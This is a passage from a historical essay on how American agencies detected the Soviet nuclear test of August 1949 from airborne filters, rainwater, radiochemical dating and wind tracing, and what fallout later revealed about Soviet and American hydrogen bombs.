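where t is the time since the explosion and k is a constant. Debris that is a week old would lose only about 3 per cent in the same four hours. A technician could therefore rule out most natural activity by measuring the filter twice. Some natural activity has a half-life of 10 to 15 hours, however, and the Air Force advised caution for up to three days.

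The filters also missed debris at times, because it often lay in thin horizontal layers and an aircraft above or below a layer collected nothing. South of Hawaii, a pair of filters exposed during a climb from about 6,400 to 9,100 metres showed high activity, although the filters exposed in level flight at the bottom and top of the climb were clean. At one point the planners thought the third cloud had passed their line of flights south of California undetected.

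Still, no other method matched the filters' range, and the Air Force already had weather squadrons flying long routes over the North Pacific, downwind of the Soviet Union. Fitting filters to these aircraft was much cheaper than building a worldwide network of microphones, and the crews could turn towards a suspicious cloud to collect more debris.

### What American explosions could not show

At Eniwetok the Air Force knew when and where each bomb would go off, and it positioned its aircraft accordingly. It concluded that aerial filtering worked if it knew the time and place in advance, the cloud rose high enough, enough aircraft were in the right positions, weather reports were available along the cloud's path, and the debris contained suitable particles. The Soviet government would not provide any of this information. The Air Force also reported that it could locate the explosions from the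 debris and the winds with surprising accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because everyone involved already knew the locations.

The Sandstone towers weighed about 50 tons each, and the particles consisted largely of iron, presumably from the towers. A bomb dropped from an aircraft would have far less metal around it to condense. Sandstone therefore didn't test detection of an air-dropped bomb, the case that had worried Oppenheimer, although Henriques's calculation suggested that it would work.

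The trials also gave no reliable estimate of how often a few routine flights would miss a bomb of unknown size, because the three successes had relied on dozens of waiting aircraft. The United States exploded no more bombs until 1951, so the permanent network had no real explosion to practise on before Joe-1.

### Rain and moss

The Navy had found a cheaper way to collect debris. In early 1948 its scientists noticed that the gamma-ray counter on their roof in Washington registered more radiation when it rained. Luther Lockhart, a chemist, visited the city's reservoir to see how the staff cleaned drinking water. They added aluminium sulphate, which formed flakes that carried fine dirt to the bottom. Lockhart's group found that the flakes also carried down fission products.

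In June 1948 he treated 2,500 gallons of old rainwater from household cisterns in the Virgin Islands and took home 5 gallons of sediment. The sediment contained yttrium and cerium isotopes in the proportions expected from Sandstone, about 14,000 kilometres away. The Navy classified his report so highly that he could not read it for a time.

A colleague then sampled ponds in Alaska and found no fission products. The Navy scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded no bomb in the air for several years, though a few ponds seem weak evidence for such a broad claim. Moss from an abandoned swimming pool in the Truk islands, near the American test sites, was very radioactive. Water from the laboratory's own roof was also very radioactive, because the roof had absorbed debris from earlier American tests and released a little with every rain. The Navy therefore put up clean aluminium roofs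 of about 93 square metres in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, and both stations were ready by April 1949.

Friedman and colleagues say they asked for $80,000 for a rainwater network while AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for aircraft filters. The Air Force objected that the rainwater method depended on rain falling at the right place and time. Friedman and colleagues reply that the method never failed for lack of rain, but the Navy could not have known this in 1949.

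### The interim network

AFOAT-1 began routine monitoring in August 1948 and struggled for the next year to get funding. It asked for $30 million for research in the first year. Oppenheimer now chaired the committee that reviewed such requests for the military's Research and Development Board. The committee would fund only work on debris and on distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, because it considered acoustic detection too unpromising and ambiguous to deserve more money. The research budget fell to $12 million and then to $6 million. A further panel recommended ending part of the research, and by 16 September 1949, when AFOAT-1 was already analysing debris from Joe-1, the Board had ordered a stop to new spending.

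Oppenheimer's committee correctly judged that detecting debris worked best, but it was wrong to think sound detection was unnecessary, because debris alone could locate an explosion only roughly. Burr notes that a fuller system, combining both methods with seismic stations, was not yet in place in 1949.

By the spring of that year the network consisted mainly of filter flights along lines from Guam and Bermuda towards the North Pole, with up to seven long flights every 48 hours. From Alaska, one aircraft flew to the Pole and back each day and another flew to Japan. These routes crossed the winds that carry air eastward out of the Soviet Union, but they left gaps between flights and between altitudes and had little chance of detecting an underground test. The Navy had shut down its university counters in September 1948. Its scientists later regretted this and believed that most of the American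 stations would have detected Joe-1.

### The alarm threshold and the first 111 alerts

Flights before the Sandstone tests had shown how much natural background radioactivity varied. After the tests, AFOAT-1 set the threshold for investigating a filter at 100 counts a minute for aircraft filters and 300 for filters at ground level. The ground-level threshold was probably higher because there is more natural radioactivity near the ground.

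A lower threshold detects thinner debris, and therefore smaller, older or more distant explosions, but it also produces more false alarms from natural radioactivity. A false alarm meant some extra flights and a few days of laboratory work. If AFOAT-1 ignored a weak reading from a real test, however, the cloud would drift on and thin out, and there might be no second chance to sample it. It therefore made sense to accept many false alarms, as long as chemists could identify them afterwards and the staff kept taking alarms seriously.

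There were 111 alerts before the one that led to Joe-1, or about two a week if the count began with the network in August 1948. Northrup and Rock say that AFOAT-1 treated every one as a possible foreign test and traced each to a cause such as a volcano, an earthquake or ordinary variation in background radioactivity. Some aircraft gave repeated false readings because they were still contaminated from flying too close to the Sandstone explosions. The alerts gave Tracerlab useful practice and could show how often the system raised a false alarm, but not how many tests it would miss.

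Based on this experience, AFOAT-1 halved the aircraft threshold to 50 counts a minute on 1 August 1949. The Navy learned of another alert in mid-August, found no debris and judged it false. The first filter of the 112th alert, on 3 September, measured 85 counts a minute, which was below the old threshold of 100. A second filter from the same aircraft measured 153.

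## How fallout revealed the Soviet test of August 1949

On 3 September 1949, a WB-29, the weather version of the B-29 bomber, caught the first debris from Joe-1 while flying its usual route from Japan to Alaska at 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres). The crew did not know that they were looking for a bomb. Northrup and Rock write that the airmen knew only that they had to depressurise the aircraft every three hours so that somebody could change the paper in the sampler. Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*, puts the temperature at such moments at about −50 °C. One sheet that had spent three hours in the airstream gave a reading of 85 counts a minute in Alaska, which became alert 112.

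### The first weekend

The news reached AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington after dinner on Saturday. The second sheet from the flight, with the count of 153, took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California, on ordinary flights. The Alaska station kept the first sheet and continued measuring it, and staff in Washington plotted each new reading.

The rate of decay alone could help distinguish bomb debris from natural radioactivity. Even the slowest-decaying natural activity on a filter drops to between a fifth and a third of its initial level in a day, whereas bomb debris that was five days old on Saturday would have kept about 80 per cent of its activity on Sunday. Northrup and Rock recall that each new point on the plot made it more evident that the air contained fresh fission products.

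The staff still found it hard to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. A classified chart from Friday's intelligence briefing, still in the room, gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

To decide where to look next, AFOAT-1 also needed to know whether the aircraft had met the front of a radioactive cloud or its tail. It scheduled one flight from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and another from California to Alaska on Monday, and both found debris. On Monday an aircraft from Guam measured about 1,000 counts a minute at 10,000 feet over the North Pacific, 20 times the threshold. By 16 September the Air Force had flown 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. A contaminated aircraft or a pocket of natural dust could explain one radioactive sample, but was very unlikely to explain more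 than 500 collected across half the northern hemisphere.

### From a sheet of paper to a list of isotopes

Tracerlab called at 3.30 in the morning on Wednesday, 7 September, to report barium and cerium, and again before nine to report molybdenum. According to Gordin, the amounts were far too large for any natural event.

The chemists first had to dissolve the filter and separate the elements. The radioactive atoms were far too few to see or weigh, so the standard method is to add a few milligrams of ordinary barium, which behaves the same way chemically. When the chemist makes the barium settle out as a solid, the radioactive barium comes with it, and weighing the solid shows how much barium was lost along the way. The chemist then does the same for molybdenum, cerium and the other elements.

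Next comes the decay curve. A technician puts each separated element under a counter and measures it again and again over several days. If A₀ is the activity at the first measurement and λ is the isotope's decay constant, which equals ln 2 divided by its half-life, the activity A after a time t follows

ln A = ln A₀ − λt

On a plot of the natural logarithm of activity against time, the decay of a pure isotope is a straight line whose slope gives the half-life. A bend in the line means that another element got through the separation. Barium-140 is an exception because it decays into lanthanum-140, which is also radioactive and builds up in the sample. A freshly purified sample therefore becomes more active for some days before it declines, and few impurities would cause the same pattern.

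The last step before dating the fallout was to calibrate the counters. A counter registers only some of the disintegrations in front of it, and the fraction differs between isotopes. Tracerlab worked out these fractions from material that Los Alamos had irradiated for the purpose.

### Dating the explosion

A single isotope can't date an explosion, because nobody knows how much of it there was to begin with or what share of the cloud went through the filter. With two isotopes from the same sample, the unknown share cancels. If λ₁ and λ₂ are their decay constants, R₀ is the ratio of their atoms at the moment of the explosion and R is the ratio that a chemist measures, the age is

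t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

This example uses invented measurements. The decay constants are 0.252 a day for molybdenum-99 and 0.054 a day for barium-140, a difference of 0.198. Suppose R₀ is 1.1 and a chemist measures a ratio of 0.15 at noon on 8 September. Then t = ln(1.1/0.15) / 0.198, or 10.1 days, so the explosion took place on the morning of 29 August. If the measured ratio were 10 per cent too high, t would be 9.6 days and the calculated time would be that evening.

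The size of this error depends on the pair of isotopes, not the age of the sample. Cerium-141 and cerium-144, which the Navy had measured after the Sandstone tests, have half-lives of about 32 and 285 days. Their ratio changes so slowly that a 10 per cent error in measuring it moves the date by five days. A laboratory that received filters fresh enough to measure molybdenum had a large advantage over one that had to use longer-lived isotopes.

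The formula also assumes that the filter caught the two elements in the same proportions as the bomb made them. Elements condense out of a fireball at different temperatures, and some spend their first seconds or minutes as a gas, so particles from different parts of the cloud can differ in composition. If this changed the ratio by 30 per cent, the date would be wrong by 1.3 days, even if the counting were exact.

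### Bomb or accident

William Webster, who handled atomic energy at the Defense Department, decided on 8 September that the Air Force might have found a Soviet nuclear explosion. Hillenkoetter's memo to Truman the next day, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *Report of Surveilance* (1949), was more cautious. It put an atomic explosion in Asia first but gave three other possible causes. One was a volcano, and there had been volcanic activity in the islands north of Japan on 2 September. Another was radioactive gas from Hanford, the American plutonium works in Washington State, which low easterly winds could have carried out to sea and higher westerly winds could have brought back. The third was waste from a Soviet atomic plant or an explosion at one.

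The volcano could not have been the source of the molybdenum-99, because that isotope decays far too fast for rock that has been underground for thousands of years to contain an appreciable amount. Hanford was also an unlikely source, because the filters held barium, cerium and zirconium, which form solids and would not have drifted across an ocean as gas.

A Soviet reactor accident was harder to exclude, and for that the chemists had to check whether different isotopes gave the same age. If a reactor has been making an isotope at a steady rate P for a time T, the number of atoms in it is

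N = (P/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT))

In a running reactor, molybdenum-99 stops accumulating after a couple of weeks, when as much decays each day as the reactor makes, while zirconium-95, with a half-life of 64 days, is still building up after three months. If a reactor blew apart after running for 100 days, the dating formula applied to its debris at that moment would give an age of about 8 days from the ratio of molybdenum to barium, 11 from molybdenum to zirconium, and 28 from barium to zirconium. Debris from a bomb would give zero for all three. The reactor debris would continue to give conflicting ages as it grew older, so chemists who had measured three or four isotopes could hardly have mistaken a reactor explosion for a bomb. Invention & Technology quotes John Manley, associate director of Los Alamos, as saying that 95 per cent of the experts analysing the data were convinced by 14 September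 that the samples came from a bomb.

A reactor that ran out of control almost as soon as it started would also have passed this check, because it would make nearly all its fission products at once. Evidence against such an accident came later, when a chemist at the University of California examined plutonium from the Alaskan rain. Northrup and Rock report that its mixture of isotopes indicated an explosion and not a reactor accident. They don't give his reasoning, but he may have relied on the scarcity of heavier isotopes, since bomb makers usually remove plutonium from the reactor before much of it has turned into them.

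### Plutonium inside, uranium outside

By 19 September AFOAT-1 had concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core and a uranium tamper, a heavy shell that reflects neutrons and holds the core together slightly longer. The evidence for the core was different from the evidence for the tamper.

The mix of fission products depends slightly on which nucleus split. A plutonium nucleus is heavier than one of uranium-235, the other possible bomb fuel, and most of the extra weight ends up in the lighter of the two fragments, so plutonium produces around ten times as much ruthenium-106 and silver-111. Northrup and Rock list silver and ruthenium among the elements that chemists identified in the samples. The September conclusion that the bomb used plutonium probably rested mainly on such ratios, because the Navy separated plutonium itself only later.

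The evidence for the tamper was neptunium-239. Ordinary uranium is almost all uranium-238, which seldom splits in a bomb of this sort but absorbs neutrons. An atom that absorbs a neutron turns into neptunium within about an hour, so a large amount of neptunium means that a large amount of ordinary uranium was close to the explosion. To determine the amount, Tracerlab needed a calibration that nobody had yet made. AFOAT-1 called Los Alamos, which irradiated uranium over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on the Monday. The work was urgent because neptunium-239 has a half-life of about 2.4 days, and only about a sixty-fourth of the bomb's neptunium was left by that Monday.

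Neptunium would not have settled the matter without the dates, since reactors full of ordinary uranium produce it all the time.

The Soviet bomb was virtually a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, which Fuchs had described to the Soviets, but the debris could not have established this. Plutonium surrounded by uranium is an obvious choice for any physicist who has both, and the debris revealed little about the explosive charges that squeezed the core, which were among the hardest parts to design. Invention & Technology, which calls the bomb "a virtual carbon copy", says the findings showed Soviet espionage on a massive scale, but the CIA did not draw that conclusion in 1949.

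The Navy's direct proof of plutonium was simple. Two chemists, Richard Baus and Luther Lockhart, extracted from the Kodiak rain a fraction that gave off about ten alpha particles a minute. Their colleague Maurice Shapiro recorded the particles' tracks in a thick photographic emulsion and measured their lengths, which depend on the particles' energy and therefore on the element that emitted them. The lengths were consistent with plutonium. The result stayed top secret for more than a dozen years, although Friedman and colleagues remember Sumner Pike, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, casually revealing it in an after-dinner speech on 28 October 1949. Reporters were present, but nobody outside the programme seems to have noticed.

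### Rainwater and the British flights

The Navy's rain stations, named Project Rain Barrel, collected debris from the same cloud without sampling flights. The gamma-ray detector at Kodiak gave a strong signal whenever it rained from 6 to 12 September and again from 13 to 17 September. The air monitor in Washington responded on 10 September, and staff collected the next rain three days later. Staff at Kodiak settled the debris out of the rainwater and sent it to Washington by special aircraft. These samples gave tens of thousands of counts a minute for the main isotopes. A filter the Air Force sent from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave only a few counts a minute, and the Navy did not think it worth taking chemists off the rain samples to analyze it.

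Historians differ on how much Rain Barrel mattered. Burr calls its results critically important to the scientific consensus. Gordin writes that AFOAT-1 relied on the filters and Tracerlab, and rather cavalierly appended the Navy's and Britain's findings to its conclusions. The order of events favours Gordin's account. The Navy dated its report 22 September, three days after AFOAT-1 had written up its own findings, although a panel of scientists had heard the Navy's results by then. Rain Barrel was a strong check by a different method, but it became indispensable only when the chemists wanted enough debris to extract plutonium.

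Gordin writes that the Americans did not know whether the bomb tested in August 1949 was the first Soviet one. Samples from the Kodiak station contained no fission products from April to August, which was some reason to think that the Soviet Union had not tested a bomb earlier that year.

The cloud had meanwhile crossed North America and was heading for Scotland. With Truman's approval, the Americans told the British about it on 10 September in a secret all-night teleprinter conference. They estimated that each cubic foot of air would contain about a quarter of a disintegration per minute. An American aircraft filter passed about 30,000 cubic feet of air an hour, so even at this low concentration an ideal filter would have collected enough material in three hours to produce some 22,000 disintegrations a minute.

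Britain had its own routine sampling flights, but Burr notes that the next was not due until 14 September, when important evidence might have been gone. Britain sent up extra aircraft, and its best filters were roughly 20 times as active as any it had exposed on comparable flights after Sandstone. Britain found the cloud because the Americans had said where it was, so its chemistry was a useful second opinion rather than a separate detection. Gordin adds that British officials were then stepping up their investigation of Fuchs, who headed the theory division at their main atomic research centre.

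The check by Los Alamos was not fully independent of Tracerlab's work. AFOAT-1 sent some debris to Roderick Spence's radiochemistry group at Los Alamos, and Spence confirmed that most of the radioactivity came from recent fission products. But he had helped Tracerlab improve its methods, and Tracerlab had calibrated its work using Los Alamos material. An error in that calibration could have misled both laboratories.

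### Following the air back to its source

To locate the test, which chemistry alone could not do, meteorologists used weather maps to trace the air's path back, day by day, from each place where an aircraft had found debris. Lester Machta of the US Weather Bureau drew the paths by hand, according to *Nearly eight decades of the Air Resources Laboratory*, a history by the NOAA laboratory that grew out of his section.

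They lacked reliable measurements of the wind over the Soviet Union for the first days of the journey. They substituted the geostrophic wind, a theoretical wind in which the push from high pressure to low exactly balances the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Its speed is

v = (g/f) × (ΔZ/Δn), with f = 2Ω sin φ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Ω the Earth's rate of rotation and φ the latitude. ΔZ/Δn is the slope of a surface of equal pressure, which weather maps show. If such a surface drops by 100 metres over 500 kilometres at 50 degrees north, the wind is about 17.5 metres a second and carries debris about 1,500 kilometres a day.

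Gordin reports that this approximation could be wrong by 25 per cent in either direction, which in the example is nearly 400 kilometres for each day of travel. The errors partly cancel if they vary from day to day, and paths from many samples narrow the area further, but the uncertainty remains large. AFOAT-1's maps of possible sources, coloured in crayon to show the probabilities, ran from 35 to 170 degrees east, almost 10,000 kilometres at the latitude of Semipalatinsk.

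The best single estimate was apparently much more accurate than this range suggests. *HYSPLIT Nuclear Applications and Emergence Response* (Chai, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a presentation by scientists at the same laboratory, puts the estimate's error at about 5 per cent of the length of the path, compared with a typical 20 per cent. The cloud had travelled roughly 6,000 kilometres when the first aircraft met it, so the estimate would have been around 300 kilometres from the real site instead of 1,200. Machta's method was reasonable, but an error a quarter of the usual size must be partly due to luck.

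### The dates in the separate reports

The bomb exploded at 0100 GMT on 29 August. The agencies' estimates, in order of the documents that contain them, were as follows.

| Who made the estimate | Date of the document | Estimated date of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| AFOAT-1 | 19 September | 27 to 30 August |
| General Vandenberg, Air Force chief of staff | 22 September | 26 to 29 August |
| Navy, from rainwater | 22 September | probably not before 24 August |
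| Weather Bureau | 29 September | 27 to 29 August |
| Los Alamos | 4 October | probably within the past month |

All the estimates except the Los Alamos one include the right day. Counting back a month from the date of the Los Alamos report gives 4 September, six days after the explosion. Aircraft had already collected debris by then, so Spence's group presumably meant the age of the samples when it measured them. If Invention & Technology is right, Tracerlab told the reviewing scientists "29 August, at 0000 Greenwich Mean Time", which was only an hour early. To get that close by design, using molybdenum and barium, the chemists would have had to know their ratio to better than 1 per cent. With the counters and calibrations of 1949, they more likely had a good estimate, uncertain by half a day or more, that happened to be very close.

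Gordin writes that the Air Force's analysts combined the chemistry with the winds and took 27 August, rather than 29 August, as the probable date, and that the Americans believed this until the mid-1950s. The wind error alone could explain the two-day difference. The debris took about five days to reach the first aircraft, and an analyst who assumed a wind speed a quarter too low would have calculated nearly seven. If so, the analysts would have done better to rely on the chemistry for the date and use the winds only for the place.

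### The Bush panel and the remaining doubts

The evidence went to a panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science during the war. Oppenheimer's membership made the panel's verdict more convincing, since he had spent much of the previous two years arguing that long-range detection would fail or was not worth its cost. The panel heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. While AFOAT-1 was preparing for the panel, the chairman of the Research and Development Board had to withdraw an order that had just stopped AFOAT-1's new spending.

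The panel reported on 20 September that the observations were consistent with the explosion of an atomic bomb whose nuclear composition was similar to that of the bomb tested in New Mexico in 1945. It had considered other explanations and thought none of them technically likely. One did fit the evidence, but according to Northrup and Rock's account of the panel's reasoning, it would have required enough plutonium to make a bomb. This reasoning was sensible, because even if the Soviet Union had only had an accident that looked like a bomb, it would have had the material for one, and American policy would have had to assume that a real bomb was close.

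Vandenberg wrote to the Secretary of Defense on 22 September that he believed a bomb had gone off over Asia. Truman had already received confirmation, on 21 September according to Lynch (2019) in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*, or on 20 September according to *Invention & Technology*.

Some doubts remained inside the government. Hillenkoetter's estimators repeated their forecast of mid-1953 on the day the panel reported, and seem either not to have known about the debris or not to have taken it into account. Other officials accepted the finding but wanted more chemical analysis. As late as 23 September, someone at a meeting on what the President should say recommended waiting a few days for a fuller analysis. Truman announced the explosion that day. His statement (Truman Library, 1949) referred to "an atomic explosion" within "recent weeks" and did not mention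 a bomb.

### The sound signals that came to light later

Seismographs had no part in finding Joe-1, though popular accounts sometimes credit them with it. When AFOAT-1 checked the seismic and acoustic records in September, the Coast and Geodetic Survey's seismographs showed no shock from the Soviet Union, and the Army's microphones appeared to have registered nothing either. Northrup and Rock say that without such data nobody could closely determine the place, time or yield. That casts doubt on the statement in Invention & Technology that the amount of debris gave a decent estimate of the yield, around 20 kilotons, especially since the filters had sampled only a minute part of a very uneven cloud.

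A later, closer review of the microphone records turned up weak signals at two stations. The earlier findings had presumably narrowed the search to a few days of recordings. The analysts used these signals to place the explosion at Semipalatinsk at 0100 GMT and to estimate its yield at about 20 kilotons.

If a station has several microphones, the order in which a pressure wave reaches them shows the direction it came from. The directions from two stations cross at the source, and the distance from there to a station then gives the time of the explosion. Arrival times at two stations would not be enough by themselves, because there are three unknowns: latitude, longitude and time. Burr puts the accuracy of the final estimate at within 100 miles and 10 minutes. These figures are consistent, since a pressure wave moving at 300 metres a second takes about nine minutes to travel 100 miles.

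It isn't clear when this happened. Northrup described the discovery in his secret history of 1962. If Gordin is right that the Americans dated the test to 27 August until the mid-1950s, either the second look at the recordings came years after the test or its result was slow to reach the people who used the date.

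## What fallout showed about hydrogen bombs

A hydrogen bomb also contains fission fuel, so it scatters the same fission products as an atomic bomb. The main difference is in the energy of the neutrons. Neutrons from fission average about 2 million electronvolts (MeV), while those from the fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, have 14 MeV. These faster neutrons cause reactions in the bomb's uranium that fission neutrons seldom cause, and the products drift away with the rest of the debris.

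### Signs of fusion, and of size

The clearest sign of fusion is uranium-237, which forms when a fast neutron knocks a neutron out of ordinary uranium. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, a top-secret laboratory report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), gives the ratio of uranium-237 to barium-140 in debris from two Soviet bombs. The ratio was 4.6 for the thermonuclear test of August 1953 and 0.16 for an ordinary atomic bomb exploded on 14 September 1954, evidently the one at Totskoye. Uranium-237 has a half-life of under seven days, so it has to be measured soon after the explosion.

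Fast neutrons also change the mix of fission products. A nucleus usually splits into one heavy and one light fragment, which makes middle-weight elements such as silver and cadmium rare, but a fast neutron makes an even split more likely. Kurchatov's laboratory put the ratio of such atoms to barium at about 0.01 for fission neutrons and 0.17 for fusion neutrons. If fusion neutrons cause a share f of the fissions, the ratio r in the debris is roughly

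r = 0.01 × (1 − f) + 0.17 × f

The Soviet bomb of August 1953 gave a silver ratio of 0.06, which would put f, the share of fissions caused by fusion neutrons, at about 0.3. But a plain plutonium bomb produces a ratio of about 0.09 without any fusion, and the formula would wrongly attribute half its fissions to fusion neutrons. Silver was therefore weak evidence of fusion unless the chemists knew which fuel had fissioned.

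*Detection and Identification of IVY (Mike)* (1952), a memo from the US Air Force's AFOAT-1, listed other signs of a hydrogen bomb three months before Mike, the first American test of a full-scale hydrogen device. AFOAT-1 expected several times more neutron captures per fission than any fission bomb could produce, an unusual mixture of plutonium isotopes, and detectable tritium. It considered carbon-14 and argon-37 less promising because the large fission bomb in the same test series would also produce them.

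As with Joe-1, the debris on a filter could not give the yield. Two weeks before Mike, the Los Alamos physicist Darol Froman said in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Discussion with Mr. Darol K. Froman* (1952) that the Russians could probably tell whether fusion had occurred, but he doubted that they could estimate the yield. A Soviet calculation later assumed 17 megatons for Mike, which had yielded 10.4.

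Pressure waves were more useful for this. The wave's period τ in theory grows with the cube root of the yield W. Analysts could compare an unknown explosion with an American one of known yield:

W₂ = W₁ × (τ₂/τ₁)³

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a 20-kiloton American bomb produced a wave with a period of 10 seconds, and a Soviet bomb produced one with a period of 27 seconds at a similar distance. The Soviet yield would be about 390 kilotons. A 10 per cent error in the period changes the estimate by about a third, so the method easily distinguishes kilotons from megatons but gives only a rough yield. The wave's strength provides a second estimate, though high-altitude winds can strengthen or weaken the wave.

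Seismographs allowed a similar comparison, but their magnitude scale is logarithmic. If magnitude rises by one for every tenfold increase in yield, an error of 0.3 in magnitude doubles or halves the estimated yield. Analysts also had to allow for the height of the explosion. American analysts could estimate yields without debris. In January 1962 the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, a panel of weapon scientists, had yield estimates for the Soviet megaton tests of the previous autumn but radiochemical data for only some of them.

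### Malenkov's claim and the test of August 1953

On 8 August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, told the Supreme Soviet that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Time magazine called the claim "something of a dud" and reported that American sampling aircraft had found no evidence of a Soviet hydrogen explosion. They had found none because the first Soviet thermonuclear test did not take place until four days after the speech. Malenkov had in effect given advance warning of the test, but American officials could not check his claim.

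The bomb exploded on 12 August on a steel tower at Semipalatinsk. Strauss, by now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that information about the test reached the Americans that night. Because it arrived so quickly, it presumably came from pressure or ground waves. On 20 August *Pravda* announced the explosion of a hydrogen bomb, and Strauss confirmed the same day that the test had involved both fission and fusion. On 31 August the Commission described a later Soviet explosion, on 23 August, as a fission explosion with a yield in the range of its own Nevada tests.

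The size of the 12 August explosion, about 400 kilotons, could not have shown whether the device used fusion. Physics Today (1996) reports that Soviet designers had finished work on an ordinary fission bomb of several hundred kilotons in the first half of 1953, though they never tested it. The United States had tested a similar bomb in 1952. Strauss told the public in March 1954 that the Soviet device had a yield "well beyond the range of regular fission", but this was true only if "regular" excluded fission bombs of this size.

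### The Bethe review

A panel under Hans Bethe, the physicist who had led theoretical work at wartime Los Alamos, examined what kind of device the Soviet Union had tested. The other members were Enrico Fermi, Richard Garwin and Lothar Nordheim. Their report, *Analysis of Joe-4*, is dated 11 September 1953, 30 days after the explosion. Its full conclusions are still secret, but Wellerstein and Geist (2017) describe the released parts in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*.

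The panel found that the bomb had used highly enriched uranium, not plutonium, and that there had been "a substantial thermonuclear reaction". It estimated the amount of uranium and the energy from fusion, and speculated about how the materials were arranged. It concluded that the device was a fission weapon made more efficient by fusion, not a two-stage bomb.

Bethe later said the analysis made clear that the weapon had a single stage, with alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, a solid fusion fuel. His recollection sounds more certain than the speculation in the released text, but Soviet documents confirm the basic design. The designers called the bomb *Sloika*, after a layered pastry, and about 80 per cent of its energy came from fission.

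Bethe had a stake in this conclusion. He had argued in 1952 that what Fuchs knew about hydrogen bombs would have misled the Soviet Union, so a Soviet two-stage bomb in 1953 would have embarrassed him. But later Soviet evidence supports the panel's main conclusion.

The panel also predicted that weapons of this type would scale poorly to larger yields. Soviet designers worked on a version with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, but Wellerstein and Geist report that by mid-1954 the designers had found it difficult to exceed 0.5 to 1 megaton within the size limit without using costly tritium. They had the larger version ready by August 1955 but never tested it, because a two-stage bomb promised more yield for about a quarter of the nuclear material. The panel was roughly right about the scaling, but the layered bomb was less of a dead end than American experts assumed. The first Soviet record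 of the two-stage idea, a January 1954 note by the physicists Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov, shows an atomic bomb in a heavy box with what looks like a *Sloika* as the second stage, a plan that the debris of August 1953 could not have revealed.

In *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, Strauss (1953) told Eisenhower on 17 September that the evidence was incomplete but that the Soviet Union was making substantial progress. He also stressed how little the United States knew about Soviet stockpiles and production, which no analysis of a single test could reveal.

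### The test of November 1955

The Soviet Union tested its two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, and Strauss announced the explosion the next day. Time's *Another Bomb* quotes him calling it the largest Soviet explosion so far and "in the range of megatons". His estimate of the size was correct and almost certainly came from pressure or ground waves, but his statement did not describe the design.

Three days later the Soviet foreign ministry confirmed the test and said that the bomb had exploded at great height to reduce fallout. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, said in Bangalore the same day that the test involved a new method of explosion. Radioactive rain fell on Japan that week, so there was debris to collect outside the Soviet Union. Bethe later recalled that the debris showed the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed, which is the central feature of a two-stage bomb.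 It is less clear how many days or weeks American chemists needed to establish this.

### What Soviet scientists collected

The United States carried out the first test of a two-stage device, Mike, at Eniwetok on 1 November 1952. Bush, who had chaired the 1949 panel on Joe-1, tried to have the test postponed. He testified in 1954 that he was "sure" it had helped the Russians, because his panel had learned so much from Soviet fallout. Oppenheimer testified that he and other advisers had expected the Soviets to "get a lot of information out of it". Both men assumed that Soviet scientists could collect fallout about as well as the Americans.

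Soviet scientists could not learn from the fallout of Mike, the American hydrogen bomb test, at least in 1952. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and Viktor Davidenko gathered fresh snow after the test in the hope of finding debris, but a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The story relies on Sakharov's memory, though a 1955 laboratory report does show that Davidenko had calculated how much radioactivity from Mike to expect in the air.

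The same report is better evidence of what the Soviet Union collected. Kurchatov and colleagues write that Soviet scientists captured debris from Mike over their own territory in March 1953, at least four months after the explosion. By then, less than a hundred-thousandth of the debris's original uranium-237 was left. The sample's activity was about 0.5 microcuries, and the laboratory estimated that it needed about 10 to identify plutonium and 50 for a thorough isotopic analysis.

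Systematic sampling began only in March 1954, during the next American series of hydrogen bomb tests in the Marshall Islands. Aircraft with filters flew north and south across the western Soviet Union to intercept the debris clouds. The planners expected debris from the first explosion by about 10 March but had found none by 20 March. They decided that the cloud had passed too far south and organised flights between Beijing and Canton, where samples were much stronger. Crews coated the aircraft with washable glue to collect more particles. In all they flew 390,000 kilometres, and the debris was still about a hundred times thinner than expected.

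| Explosion | Uranium-237 to barium-140 | Silver-111 to barium-140 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet layered bomb, 12 August 1953 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| American, 28 February 1954 | 0.9 | 0.073 |
| American, 26 March 1954 | 1.65 | 0.045 |
| American, 4 May 1954 | 1.9 | 0.044 |

Kurchatov's laboratory correctly concluded that all three American bombs were thermonuclear. The low level of uranium-237 from the first bomb puzzled its scientists, who suggested that the bomb had either contained less ordinary uranium or produced fewer fast neutrons. They also looked for beryllium-7, a possible sign of lithium fuel, but cosmic rays also make it in the atmosphere, and filters flown before the cloud arrived had caught just as much.

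The American bombs had two stages and the Soviet bomb of August 1953 had one, but the laboratory judged that overall they were similar. Its chemists had fresh debris from three explosions and could tell from it that fusion had taken place, but not how the bombs worked.

The report recommended better samplers and instruments that would let a crew detect a radioactive cloud during a flight. In 1958, nine years after the American network detected Joe-1, the Soviet defence ministry set up a permanent service to monitor foreign nuclear tests.

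### Did fallout give away the design?

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argued that Mike's debris may have given the Soviet Union the key idea behind the two-stage bomb. When fusion fuel burns under strong compression, its neutrons are so densely packed that a uranium nucleus can absorb many of them in quick succession. American scientists found two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, that had formed this way in Mike's debris. A competent chemist who detected such heavy atoms could infer that something had compressed the fuel far more than ordinary explosives can.

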